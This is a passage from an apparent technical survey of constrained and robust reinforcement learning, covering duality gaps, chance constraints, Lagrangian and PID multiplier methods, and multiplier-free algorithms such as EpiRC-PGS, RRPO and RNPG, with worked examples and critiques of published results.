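As in the two-model example, the gap can return if the Lagrangian uses the probability itself. Suppose the posterior distribution of the risky action's cost is normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With the same limit of 0.6 and required probability of 0.75, the primal value is about 0.45 and the dual value is about 0.51.

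*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) extends the approach to rewards whose distribution is only partly known, again with known transitions. If the rewards can take any real value, the problem is still a second-order cone program for several kinds of uncertainty about their distribution, including uncertainty described by moments.

For uncertain transitions with a Dirichlet posterior, Delage and Mannor maximise a second-order approximation of the expected return. The resulting policy falls short of the best percentile by an amount of order 1/√(δN), where N is the smallest number of transitions observed from any state-action pair. Tightening δ from 10% to 1% therefore requires ten times as much data for the same error bound. The approximation isn't concave in the policy, but they found that global optimisation methods gave useful solutions.

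This method's objective doesn't contain δ, so the method selects the same policy for every confidence level. This works when data are plentiful, because returns under plausible models are then close together and a policy with a high average return also has a high percentile return. The method helps least when data are scarce, which is when a designer most needs the percentile guarantee.

### Why dynamic programming fails

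*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody has found a state-by-state algorithm for the percentile criterion. It considers criteria that depend only on the distribution of a policy's return over models and never fall when the return rises in every model. If the true model is unknown but fixed, only the worst case and the best case, and not percentiles or CVaR, satisfy Bellman equations, which link the values of states, for all problems with independent uncertainty in each state.

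Even the average return over models does not satisfy the Bellman equation. In their example, a process earns 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability X, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At γ = ½ the average return is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386, but putting this value into the Bellman equation gives 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 ≈ 1.347. The equation does not account for the fact that a process which has just continued probably has a high X. For the same reason, fixing X at its mean of ½ gives a return of only 1.333, which is below the average over models. If the process incurred costs instead of rewards, a designer who planned with the mean model would underestimate the average cost.

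Benyamine and colleagues suggest either enlarging the state, as the method based on transition counts does, or applying a risk measure separately at each step. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) takes the stepwise approach, applying a posterior quantile inside the Bellman equation and updating the posterior as data arrive.

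Taking a quantile at each stage can be too optimistic compared with taking the same quantile of the total return. Suppose a route has two stages, and each has an independent 4% chance of being dangerous under the posterior. The 5% quantile at each stage leaves out the danger there, but the chance that at least one stage is dangerous is 7.8%, so these quantiles can't give a designer 95% confidence in the whole route.

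### Stricter constraints that are easier to solve

A credible set gives a valid guarantee, but it can be much too cautious. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one action and three possible outcomes, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and the required confidence is 80%. A standard credible set contains every model within a certain distance of the mean. In the worst of these models, the outcome with reward −1 has probability 0.18, so the guaranteed reward is 0.025.

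The exact percentile is easy to calculate here because the probability of the bad outcome follows a beta distribution. With 80% confidence, that probability is at most 0.077, which guarantees a reward of 0.153, about six times the credible set's guarantee. The posterior probability that the bad outcome has a probability of at least 0.18 is only about 2%. The credible set is too large because it allows for errors in every direction, including shifts between the two outcomes with equal rewards. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) reduces this excess by adapting the set's shape to the problem.

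Another option is to limit CVaR over models, the average expected cost in the worst fraction δ of the posterior. Unlike CVaR over episodes, this measure is convex in the lottery, because a lottery's expected cost in each model is the weighted average of its policies' expected costs. History-dependent policies therefore have no duality gap under Slater's condition.

Any policy that meets this CVaR limit also satisfies the percentile constraint, but the limit may rule out every policy. In the example with 20 models, the worst 5% is the single worst model, whose expected cost is at least 6.25 for every q. So no policy meets a CVaR limit of 2, although the percentile constraint permits any q up to 0.2.

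The survey describes Chen and Bowling's related 2012 method for maximising reward. The designer draws N models from the posterior and scores a policy by its average return over the k models where it does worst. This score can approximate CVaR or the worst case, and the designer can optimise it by solving a game. Their condition for efficient approximation covers criteria that never give a better percentile more weight than a worse one, which includes CVaR and the worst case but not a single percentile. With uncertain transitions, the computation takes polynomial time only for a fixed horizon, because the best policy may depend on the whole history.

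*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also applies a coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR, to the posterior. Its loss is convex in the occupancy measure under each model. But a stationary policy has a different occupancy measure in each model, so the argument for zero duality gap in one known model doesn't apply.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in each of M sampled models. The models are drawn from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, centred on a prior guess of the dynamics. If M is large enough, at least one sample is probably close to the true dynamics, and a slightly tighter limit accounts for the remaining difference. The paper proves that with high probability every policy the algorithm runs is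 safe, even during learning.

The theorem can require a very large M, because M grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With four dimensions, a bound of 2 on the size of the error in the prior guess, and a 5% chance that no sample is close, M must be at least about 8,900, and high precision requires more. Vignola and colleagues needed far fewer samples in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their method met the limit throughout training. A version that enforced the limit only in the posterior mean model broke it in both tasks. Their policies choose one action per state, so the zero-gap result for lotteries doesn't cover them.

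Checking a finished policy is much easier than optimising one. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses sampled environments to bound the probability that a policy performs worse than a stated level in a new environment. Leaving out the worst samples raises both the stated level and the bound on the risk. The same idea works for a cost limit if the designer can compute the policy's expected cost in each sampled model. If the policy meets the limit in all 59 of 59 new sampled models, the designer can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 95% of models. If the test allows the policy to break the limit in one model, it needs 93 models. These numbers hold whether or not the training problem had a duality gap, as long as the designer didn't use the test models to choose the policy.

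## What do Lagrangian algorithms do when there is a gap?

A Lagrangian algorithm can fail in three ways. First, the dual value it computes may be higher than the reward of any permitted policy. Second, its policy search may stop at a policy that does not maximise the Lagrangian. Third, its final policy may break the limit even though the policies of the whole run meet it on average. Only the first is a duality gap. The other two also happen in problems without a gap, so an unsafe or unstable training run is not evidence that strong duality fails. Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not rule out convergence to the best permitted policy.

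All three failures appear in the two-step example without memory, where the probability of taking the risky action at least once cannot exceed 0.36. The best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability q = 0.2 at each step and earns 0.40, while the dual value is 0.72.

### Exact best responses

Suppose the algorithm maximises the Lagrangian exactly before each update of λ. While λ is below 2, the maximiser is "always risky", which falls short of the required safety by 0.64, so λ rises by 0.64η, where η is the step size. Once λ is above 2, the maximiser is "always safe", which exceeds the requirement by 0.36, so λ falls by 0.36η. λ settles near 2, its correct dual value, but the policy keeps switching between the two, playing "always risky" in 36% of rounds and "always safe" in the rest.

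What the user gets depends on what the user keeps from this run.

| Policy kept | Reward | Probability of any risky action |
|---|---|---|
| last policy, if λ was below 2 | 2.00 | 1 |
| last policy, if λ was above 2 | 0 | 0 |
| lottery over all rounds | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| average of the action probabilities | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| best permitted policy without memory | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Only the lottery achieves the full dual value while staying within the limit, and it is not a memoryless policy. The run never comes near q = 0.2.

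### Gradient steps

Most algorithms in use change the policy slightly in the direction that raises the Lagrangian, then change λ slightly, rather than computing best responses. At λ = 1.25, the best permitted policy, q = 0.2, is a stationary point of the Lagrangian, but it is a minimum in q, so gradient ascent moves away from it.

The slope of the Lagrangian in each step's probability is 1 − λ(1 − q). If q drifts up to 0.21, the slope turns positive and pushes q higher. The violation also raises λ, which pushes q back, but not enough. Write x and y for small deviations of q and λ. With small steps they follow

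x′ = 1.25x − 0.8y and y′ = 1.6ηx,

where η is now the speed of λ relative to the policy. The trace of this system is 1.25 for every η, and a positive trace means that the deviations grow. No choice of the two learning rates fixes this.

The policy ends up at one of the extremes and can stay there for a long time. "Always safe" is a local maximum of the Lagrangian whenever λ is above 1. "Always risky" is a local maximum for every λ, because making one step safer doesn't help when the other step is certain to break the limit. If exploration keeps q at or below 0.99, the Lagrangian's slope at q = 0.99 is 1 − 0.01λ, so λ has to pass 100 before the policy starts to become safer, although the correct dual value is 2. The policy then moves to "always safe" and stays there until λ drops below 1. If λ moves slowly compared with the policy and η is 0.1 per round, each cycle has about 1,550 rounds of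 almost certain failure followed by 2,750 rounds without any risk. The average failure rate is again 36%.

Closing the duality gap doesn't remove this trap. If the state includes a flag for whether the policy has already taken the risky action, the gap is zero, but "always risky" is still a local maximum. That policy never reaches the second step without having taken the risky action, so it gets no gradient for what to do there. Starting some training episodes in that state would remove the trap. This is why convergence theorems for policy gradients often assume a start distribution that covers every state.

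### Adding a quadratic penalty

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term with a weight c > 0:

A(π, λ) = f(π) − [max(0, λ − c g(π))² − λ²] / (2c).

Where λ exceeds c g(π), the augmented Lagrangian equals f + λg − (c/2)g². The term −(c/2)g² is zero when the constraint holds with equality and lowers the value otherwise. In the two-step example, the slope of g at q = 0.2 is −1.6, so the second derivative of the augmented Lagrangian at that point is 2.5 − 2.56c. This is negative for c above about 0.98, and the best permitted policy then becomes a local maximum. This also holds if the two steps may have different probabilities.

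A somewhat larger weight c makes the best permitted policy the global maximum. At λ = 1.25, "always risky" scores 1.2 − 0.205c, which falls below 0.40 once c exceeds about 3.9. The augmented Lagrangian's lowest bound is then 0.40, the true primal value, so the gap closes without memory or lotteries. The gap also closes in the other examples. The delivery robot's best permitted route, the middle one, never maximised the ordinary Lagrangian, but it does maximise the augmented one at λ = 5 and c = 7. The long, middle and short routes then score about 1.8, 2 and 1.5. For the maintenance machine with an uncertain success rate, c = 5 is enough.

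If policies are plotted as points in a plane, the quadratic term bends the Lagrangian's straight line into a parabola, and a narrow enough parabola can reach the bottom of a dent in the boundary of the set of points.

The squared term makes the inner problem no longer an ordinary MDP, because the square of an expected total is not an expected total. Dynamic programming therefore no longer applies, and the user has to rely on gradient search, which can still get stuck at "always risky" because that policy remains a local maximum for every c. A very large c also makes the policy's updates sensitive to small errors in the measured margin.

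*PIGDreamer* (2025), a paper on safe learning from partial observations, obtains the augmented Lagrangian by minimising the Lagrangian plus (λ − λₖ)²/μₖ over λ, where λₖ is the current multiplier. Solving for λ gives the quadratic penalty above with c = μₖ/2. The method never lowers μₖ during training, so a penalty weight that starts too small for a problem with a gap may later become large enough.

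### The algorithms in use

PPO-Lagrangian, the standard baseline, builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the action probabilities. PPO-Lagrangian scores an action by its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, where an advantage compares the action with the policy's average behaviour. After each batch, it updates λ by the usual primal-dual rule, using the measured cost.

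The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit. It notes that the method needs only small changes to existing code, but that the policy violates the constraint if λ adjusts too slowly. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, says that users often struggle to find a compromise because a large initial λ or learning rate may leave the agent with a low reward, while small values may let it violate the constraints.

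The zero-gap theorem covers the usual problem for PPO-Lagrangian, an expected-cost limit in one simulator. The theorem on dual descent also assumes that the policy class is rich and that the algorithm nearly solves the inner problem before each change to λ, whereas PPO-Lagrangian takes only a few limited gradient steps. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains its value estimates on the penalised reward r − λc and updates λ more slowly than its other parameters. Its convergence theorem assumes that every local minimum of the constraint cost meets the limit, and guarantees only a feasible policy, which may not be optimal.

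PID-controlled multipliers, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, treat λ as the output of a controller. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, then

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (recent change in e)).

The ordinary multiplier update uses only the integral part. The proportional part has the same effect as the quadratic penalty in an augmented Lagrangian. With penalty weight c, the gradient of f + λg − (c/2)g² is ∇f + (λ − cg)∇g. Since the violation is e = −g, the multiplier on ∇g is λ + ce, the sum of the integral term λ and a proportional term with K_P = c.

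When there is a gap, the proportional gain must be large enough to offset the upward curve of the Lagrangian. Below that threshold (0.98 in the two-step example), the policy still moves away. In the two-state machine with a known model, by contrast, the Lagrangian is flat at the right multiplier, so any positive gain damps the oscillation. A small gain that works on an ordinary benchmark may therefore fail for a chance constraint.

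### What recent experiments report

Studies from 2026 agree that multipliers oscillate, and most of them study problems where theory predicts little or no gap.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability a widely recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. The paper deals with constraints that apply in every state, and uses a neural network to output a multiplier for each state. The network worsens the instability because raising the multiplier at a hazard can also raise it in nearby safe states, and because a gradient step on the network's weights doesn't change the multipliers by the amounts that dual ascent prescribes. The proposed remedy includes a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting.

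PID control helps but needs tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian on a task with several constraints, using gains similar to those in the original PID study. The costs stayed fairly steady near their limits only within a narrow range of gains, such as an integral gain of 0.001. The paper suggests that the robustness found with one constraint can weaken when several constraints act on the same policy. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensates for it. Its update rule includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. The method oscillated less in simulation but has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

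*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian and a second Lagrangian method for 100,000 iterations on three driving scenarios (lane changes, overtaking and intersections), starting from λ = 5. When the car violated the safety constraint, λ grew quickly and multiplied the policy gradient, so the gradients became very large and the value estimates oscillated. Tracking cost and the share of unsafe states also oscillated in all three scenarios. The study used a single random seed, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods, but the mechanism is plausible. Dividing the policy's gradient by 1 + λ partly avoids the problem by keeping the step size roughly constant however large λ becomes.

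### Proportional-integral control for chance constraints

*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu et al., 2021) uses that rescaling in a method for chance constraints. A longer version, *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan et al., 2021), adds a sensitivity analysis and a test on a robot. Both papers treat a fixed quadratic penalty as pure proportional control and the ordinary Lagrangian method as pure integral control. A small penalty leaves a permanent violation and a large one makes the policy oscillate, while integral control reacts late and overshoots. The new method adds the proportional and integral terms together.

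Chance constraints make overshooting especially bad. If the required safety is 99.9% and the current policy is never safe, each round adds 0.999 to the integral. A perfectly safe policy subtracts only 0.001 per round, so it takes 999 safe rounds to undo one round of the unsafe policy. Peng and colleagues therefore use what they call integral separation, which switches the integral off while the violation is above 0.2, runs it at 30% speed between 0.05 and 0.2, and runs it at full speed below 0.05. Starting from policies that were safe less than half the time, training with integral separation met the constraint and earned more reward than training without it, which soon reached 100% safety and then stayed overcautious for a long time.

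Integral separation relies on the proportional term to correct a very unsafe policy, and that term may be too weak. In the two-step example at q = 0.99, the violation is 0.64 and the integral term is off. The proportional gain of 15 that Peng and colleagues use gives a multiplier of about 9.6, far below the 100 needed to move the policy back toward safety, so the policy would stay unsafe.

In the main test, a simulated car was meant to follow another closely while keeping a gap of more than 2 metres for all 40 steps of 0.1 seconds. The required probability of keeping the gap for all 40 steps was 90% or 99.9%, and each method had five runs.

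| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| penalty, weight 12 | highest reward, but misses both requirements |
| penalty, weight 80 | misses both requirements and oscillates |
| integral only | roughly meets both, but oscillates at 90% |
| separated proportional-integral | meets both without periodic oscillation, and earns more than integral only |

The integral-only method needed a gain of 18, because a gain of 0.6 gave terrible results. With the proportional term added, 0.6 was the best integral gain tried.

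The sensitivity results at 90% are weaker than the summary suggests. Across 13 settings of the gains and the separation speed, the average probability of safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, and it was below 90% in six of them. This is expected of an integral controller, which steers towards the limit itself and not to the safe side of it. A user who needs 90% would do better to train for a slightly stricter requirement. Noise also matters, because Peng and colleagues estimate safety from 4,096 simulated trajectories per round. At 99.9%, only about four of those fail, so the standard error is about half the tolerated failure rate.

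Peng and colleagues required the physical robot to keep 0.9 metres from a moving obstacle over 25 steps with a probability of 99%. They ran five scenarios, and in two of them the obstacle behaved aggressively, for instance by blocking the robot's way. The robot avoided a collision in all five and kept the required distance most of the time, but five scenarios are too few to confirm a 99% probability.

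The car's policy picks one action based on the current speeds and distance, without information on whether the episode has already failed. Such restrictions can produce a gap, but Peng and colleagues report neither a dual value nor the best permitted reward. Their results show that training stabilizes, but not how much reward the final policy gives up.

### Robust primal-dual methods

The first algorithms for robust constrained MDPs, by Russel and colleagues (2020) and Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), combined existing methods. They estimated the current policy's performance in its worst model, then passed these estimates to an ordinary policy-improvement method. Wang and colleagues object that the worst model changes with the policy, so inserting robust values into an ordinary policy gradient does not give the gradient of the robust value, and a step in the resulting direction may not improve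 the policy.

The gradient goes wrong when the algorithm weights states by how often the policy visits them in the training simulator instead of in the worst model. The change of model is not quite the cause. If one model is strictly the worst, a small change of policy doesn't alter which model that is when the set is finite, and for smooth infinite sets the effect of the change in model cancels to first order. This is the envelope theorem, which Kitamura and colleagues use to compute robust gradients. In the maintenance machine with a training value of p = 0.5, the wrong weighting shifts the balance between reward and constraint by 10% at the best permitted policy. A multiplier that is 10% larger corrects this, because only one state has a real choice. With several such states, the error can differ from state to state, and then a single multiplier can't correct them all.

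Wang and colleagues use the true gradient. Each round of their method does the following:

1. It lowers λ in proportion to the worst-case margin, or raises it if the margin is negative, subtracts a small multiple of λ itself, and keeps the result between 0 and a cap.
2. It moves the policy along the gradient of the robust reward plus λ times the gradient of the robust utility.

Wang and colleagues prove that after about 1/ε⁴ rounds, some round has updates of size at most 2ε, so its policy and multiplier are nearly stationary. The proof needs gradients that change smoothly, so for contamination, where the worst case contains a minimum over states, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. Ma and colleagues describe the method as assuming strong duality, but Wang and colleagues say that strong duality may fail, and they claim only stationarity.

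Such a method can settle despite a gap because of the small multiple of λ in step 1. This term adds (b/2)λ² to the function minimised over λ, with a weight b that shrinks over time. If λ changes much faster than the policy, it stays close to the violation divided by b. The policy updates then in effect increase the reward minus the squared violation divided by 2b, which is again a quadratic penalty. In the two-step example with b = 0.01, the method has a resting point at q ≈ 0.208, where the policy fails in 37.3% of episodes instead of 36%. The excess disappears as b shrinks.

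A stationary point can also violate the robust constraint. Wang and colleagues prove that the nearly stationary policy violates it by at most 2ε if the multiplier λ stays strictly below its cap. They then claim, without this condition, that the algorithm always returns a feasible policy. Their cap is twice the largest possible reward divided by the Slater margin, or about 11 in the two-step example. If a run of that example starts at q = 0.99, λ rises to 11 and the policy stays almost always risky. This point is stationary because neither variable moves any more, but the policy breaks the limit by 0.64. A user should therefore check whether λ has ended at its cap. The theorem also applies to the policy from the round with the smallest updates, while the pseudocode returns the last policy.

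Wang and colleagues tested their robust method on random MDPs, an 8 × 8 frozen lake and a taxi task, with a 20% or 30% chance that an adversary picks the next state. A non-robust primal-dual method violated the worst-case constraint. The robust method and a heuristic in the style of the 2020 algorithms both met it, and the robust method earned more reward. Nobody computed the best reward achievable under the constraint for these tasks, so it is unknown how far the robust method falls short of it.

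### When the two gradients cancel

Even at the right multiplier, the policy step of a robust method can get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for every discount factor there is a two-model robust constrained MDP and a multiplier for which some policy is strictly better on the Lagrangian than all its neighbours but far from the best. The start distribution covers every state, so unvisited states are not the cause. With one known model, policy gradients find the optimum under this condition.

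In their example both totals are costs, and the algorithm minimises their weighted sum. Every episode starts in one of four states with equal probability, and two of the states matter for the decision:

- **State 1.** Action a₁ costs 0 on the objective and 1 on the constraint. Action a₂ costs 1 on the objective and 0 on the constraint. Both lead to state 2.
- **State 2.** Both actions cost 1 on the objective and 1 on the constraint. In the first model, a₁ leads back to state 1 and a₂ stays. In the second model, the controller stays in state 2 whatever it does.

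The other two states only ensure that the first model is always worse for the objective and the second is always worse for the constraint. The totals below are for λ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Worst objective cost | Worst constraint cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | a₂ | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
| a₁ | a₂ | 1.50 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| a₂ | a₁ | 1.75 | 1.50 | 3.25 |
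| a₁ | a₁ | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.00 |

Under the policy "always a₂", switching to a₁ in state 1 alone saves as much on the objective as it adds to the constraint. Switching in state 2 alone brings the controller back to state 1 in the first model, where a₂ still costs 1 on the objective, so nothing improves. Only switching in both states helps, but a gradient measures the effect of each small change separately and so misses this improvement. Adjusting the costs slightly in favour of a₂ turns this flat spot into a strict local minimum.

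The trap depends on evaluating the two costs in different models. If the first model applied to both, returning to state 1 would help immediately, because the costs sum to 1 there and to 2 in state 2. The robust Lagrangian omits the saving on the constraint because it evaluates the constraint in the model where the controller never returns.

According to the theorem, the loss is at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). The printed proof uses an adjustment of γ/4, which gives only a third of this bound, but an adjustment of γ/12 gives the full bound, so the theorem holds. A later erratum concerns the alternative method that the paper proposes.

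This failure can occur even without a duality gap. If the limit on the constraint cost is 1.75, "always a₁" meets it exactly and minimises the Lagrangian at λ = 1, so the primal and dual values are equal. The trapped policy is safe, but its objective cost is 1.75, compared with 1.25 for the best policy.

The theorem also does not show that the complete algorithm fails on this example, because the theorem holds λ fixed, while a primal-dual method keeps changing it. "Always a₂" has a constraint cost of 1.50 against a limit of 1.75, so λ falls. Once λ is slightly below 1, switching to a₁ in state 1 lowers the Lagrangian, and the switch in state 2 then lowers it further. With the adjustment of γ/12, the policy moves away from "always a₂" once λ is below about 0.92. The theorem does rule out a general proof that relies on policy gradients to solve the inner problem for every λ.

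### Lagrangian baselines with five constraints

Kitamura and colleagues also ran complete Lagrangian methods on small random problems with five constraints, averaging over ten random seeds. The baseline took 1,000 or 10,000 policy-gradient steps between updates of the multipliers λ, kept the best policy from each inner search, and used the best of three learning rates for λ. One variant averaged the action probabilities of all policies so far.

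| Problem | States and actions | Lagrangian result |
|---|---|---|
| five random models | 7 and 4 | averaged action probabilities find no permitted policy |
| rectangular set around one model | 5 and 3 | the individual policies include no permitted one |
| one known model | 7 and 4 | averaged occupancy measures come close to the optimum, averaged action probabilities don't |

With one known model there is no duality gap, so the failure in that row comes entirely from averaging the wrong quantity. For the two robust problems, Kitamura and colleagues computed neither the dual value nor the true optimum, so their experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. The multipliers may have oscillated, the inner search may have stopped early, or no multiplier may have made the best permitted policy a maximiser.

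They also conclude that because averaging action probabilities fails, methods based on lotteries over policies, including that of Zhang and colleagues, are invalid. This is true only if the user deploys the averaged probabilities as one policy. If the user draws one policy per episode, the expected totals are by definition averages over the policies, and the guarantee holds.

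## Do methods without multipliers do better?

Instead of weighing the reward against the constraint, a method without multipliers switches between them: it reduces the violation when the current policy breaks the limit and raises the reward when it doesn't. In the two-step example without memory, small gradient steps under this switching rule lead to q = 0.2, the best permitted policy, which Lagrangian methods move away from. The policy keeps crossing the limit in both directions while drifting along it towards the highest reward. The rule also handles a bad start better. At q = 0.99, a Lagrangian method moves towards safety only once λ passes 100, while the switching rule does so from the first round because it ignores the reward until the limit is met.

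A duality gap is therefore no obstacle to these methods. Their guarantees depend on whether gradient steps can find the policy with the smallest violation. Several papers from 2024 and 2025 give such guarantees for worst-case constraints, but results from 2026 refute one of these guarantees and limit how the others can be interpreted.

### Bisecting on a reward target

Kitamura and colleagues use the epigraph form, a standard rewriting of constrained problems. For a reward target y, let a policy's shortfall be the larger of y − f(π), the missing reward, and −g(π), the constraint violation. A policy with a shortfall of zero or less is permitted and earns at least y. The primal value is the highest target for which such a policy exists, whether or not there is a duality gap.

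The delivery robot, whose best permitted route no multiplier could select, shows the difference.

| Route | Reward | Margin | Shortfall at y = 2 | Shortfall at y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| middle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| short | 10 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

At y = 2, the middle route has the lowest shortfall and meets the target. At y = 3, no route meets the target, so it is too high. A reward target and a limit together form a corner, which can reach into a dent in the cloud of points where a multiplier's straight line can't.

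The algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues, EpiRC-PGS, searches for the highest achievable target by bisection:

1. Take the midpoint of the current interval as the target y.
2. Lower the shortfall by gradient steps. In each step, find the largest of the amounts (the missing reward or one of the violations), compute the worst model for it, and move the policy along the gradient of that amount alone.
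3. If the shortfall reaches zero, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.

Ten rounds shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. According to the paper's main result, the final policy is within ε of the best permitted reward and breaks no limit by more than ε, after about 1/ε⁴ robust policy evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This was meant to be the first such guarantee for robust constrained MDPs. The guarantee depends on step 2, because if the gradient search stops too early, the algorithm rejects an achievable target, and bisection never returns to the discarded half.

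### Switching between repair and reward

Ma and colleagues start from CRPO, an algorithm that Xu, Liang and Lan published in 2021 for constrained problems without model uncertainty. CRPO improves a violated constraint if there is one and the reward otherwise. At the end it returns a randomly drawn policy from the rounds in which the constraints held. RRPO (Rectified Robust Policy Optimization) uses worst-case totals instead and remembers a reward target d₀ together with the policy that reached it. With a tolerance δ, each round does one of three things:

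1. If every constraint holds and the reward is at least d₀ − δ, it saves the policy and sets d₀ to its reward.
2. If a constraint fails by more than δ, it takes a natural gradient step to improve that constraint.
3. If the constraints hold but the reward is below d₀ − δ, it takes a step to improve the reward.

The printed pseudocode leaves the policy unchanged in case 1. With exact evaluations, the same policy would be acceptable again in the next round, so the algorithm would never improve it. An implementation therefore has to take a reward step after saving the policy, as CRPO does.

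In a 4 × 6 gridworld, Ma and colleagues trained agents whose moves always went as intended, then tested them on a slippery floor. CRPO learned the shortest path, which passes close to obstacles, while RRPO learned a longer path that stays safe when the agent slips. In the Mountain Car task, with a penalty for speeds above 0.06, they raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO again incurred much lower penalties than CRPO. CRPO does not account for model uncertainty, so both tests show the benefit of training for the worst case rather than of dropping the multiplier.

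The third test is more relevant. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust primal-dual method did. A robust policy gradient method without the constraint earned the most reward but exceeded the limit. This is only one task, and nobody knows whether it has a duality gap, so the primal-dual method may have done worse for some other reason, such as its tuning.

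### Minimising a single maximum

Ganguly and Ghosh remove the bisection. They write the objective as a cost to minimise, and their method, RNPG (robust natural policy gradient), looks for the policy with the lowest score

max{ F(π)/K, −g(π) },

where F(π) is the worst-case objective cost and K is a large constant. (The paper writes K as λ, but it isn't a multiplier and never changes during training.) With several constraints, −g(π) is the largest violation.

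A large K makes violations dominate the score. If costs per step lie between 0 and 1, F(π) is at most 1/(1 − γ), so a permitted policy scores at most 1/((1 − γ)K). The policy with the lowest score therefore can't exceed any limit by more than that, and its objective cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. In each round, RNPG finds the largest term, computes the worst model for it, and takes a natural gradient step on that term. It returns the policy with the lowest score in the run.

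Ganguly and Ghosh state two rates:

- If the best permitted policy meets every limit with a known margin ξ, then about 1/(ξ²ε²) rounds give a policy within ε of the optimum that breaks no limit.
- Without this margin, about 1/ε⁴ rounds give a policy within ε of the optimum that breaks no limit by more than ε.

The second rate is slower because K then has to be of order 1/ε. An error of ε in the objective cost changes the score by only ε/K, so the algorithm has to minimise the score to an accuracy of order ε².

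The experiments compared running times in seconds.

| Task | RNPG | Epigraph method, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph method, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| river-swim | 49 | 191 | 290 |
| random MDP | 78 | 290 | 453 |
| frozen lake | 160 | 454 | 620 |
| garbage collector | 177 | 345 | 490 |

Ganguly and Ghosh report a single running time per task for RNPG without stating the discount factor. Robust evaluation takes longer as γ approaches 1, so the comparison at γ = 0.995 may be unfair to the epigraph method. The running times also depend on how many rounds each method was allowed, and the epigraph method had 10 bisection rounds of 100 steps each.

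RNPG also found better policies, which matters more than its speed. In the river-swim task, where a swimmer gains reward at the river's ends but faces more danger downstream, only RNPG found a policy that met the constraint. In the random MDP, with 15 states and 20 actions, it met the constraint and earned more than the epigraph method. A variant of RNPG that measured policy changes by squared distance, as the epigraph method does, was also faster than that method but sometimes violated the river-swim constraint. This suggests that removing the bisection saves the time, while the natural gradient makes training more stable.

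All of these runs used K = 50. At this K, the bound above allows a constraint violation of 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and 4 when γ = 0.995, so it doesn't guarantee the feasible policies found in the experiments.

### Average cost instead of discounted totals

Discounting doesn't suit systems that run indefinitely when their operators care about the average cost per step. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (November 2025) applies RNPG's score to worst-case average costs.

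The usual way of estimating a policy's value can fail without a discount factor. With discounting, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the estimate's error by a factor of γ, but for averages there is no such factor. The paper's critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values, therefore measures errors with a semi-norm, a distance that ignores a constant added to all values. Earlier work had found a semi-norm in which the error does shrink, provided that under every policy and every model the controller can eventually get from any state to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle.

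The stated guarantee is about 1/ε⁴ samples with a slackness assumption and 1/ε⁶ without one. The paper lists the same numbers for RNPG, which uses about 1/ε² samples per round to evaluate the policy. That is too few without the slackness assumption, because RNPG's error bound then requires evaluations accurate to order ε², which takes about 1/ε⁴ samples per round and 1/ε⁸ in total.

### Two models and a false local minimum

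In April 2026 an erratum to the epigraph paper withdrew its main result. The proof had relied on a theorem that every stationary point of the shortfall (a policy that gradient steps no longer change) is a global minimum. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, which Kitamura and Ghosh wrote with Ayoub, Chu and Szepesvári, shows that the theorem does not hold in general for robust MDPs, even with two models and no constraint.

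The example has states s₁, s₂ and s₊. Leaving s₊ costs 1 and everything else is free. Episodes start in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9. In the first model:

- Action a₁ leads to s₁ from both s₁ and s₂.
- Action a₂ leads from s₁ to the costly state s₊ and from s₂ back to s₂.
- From s₊ the controller always moves to s₂.

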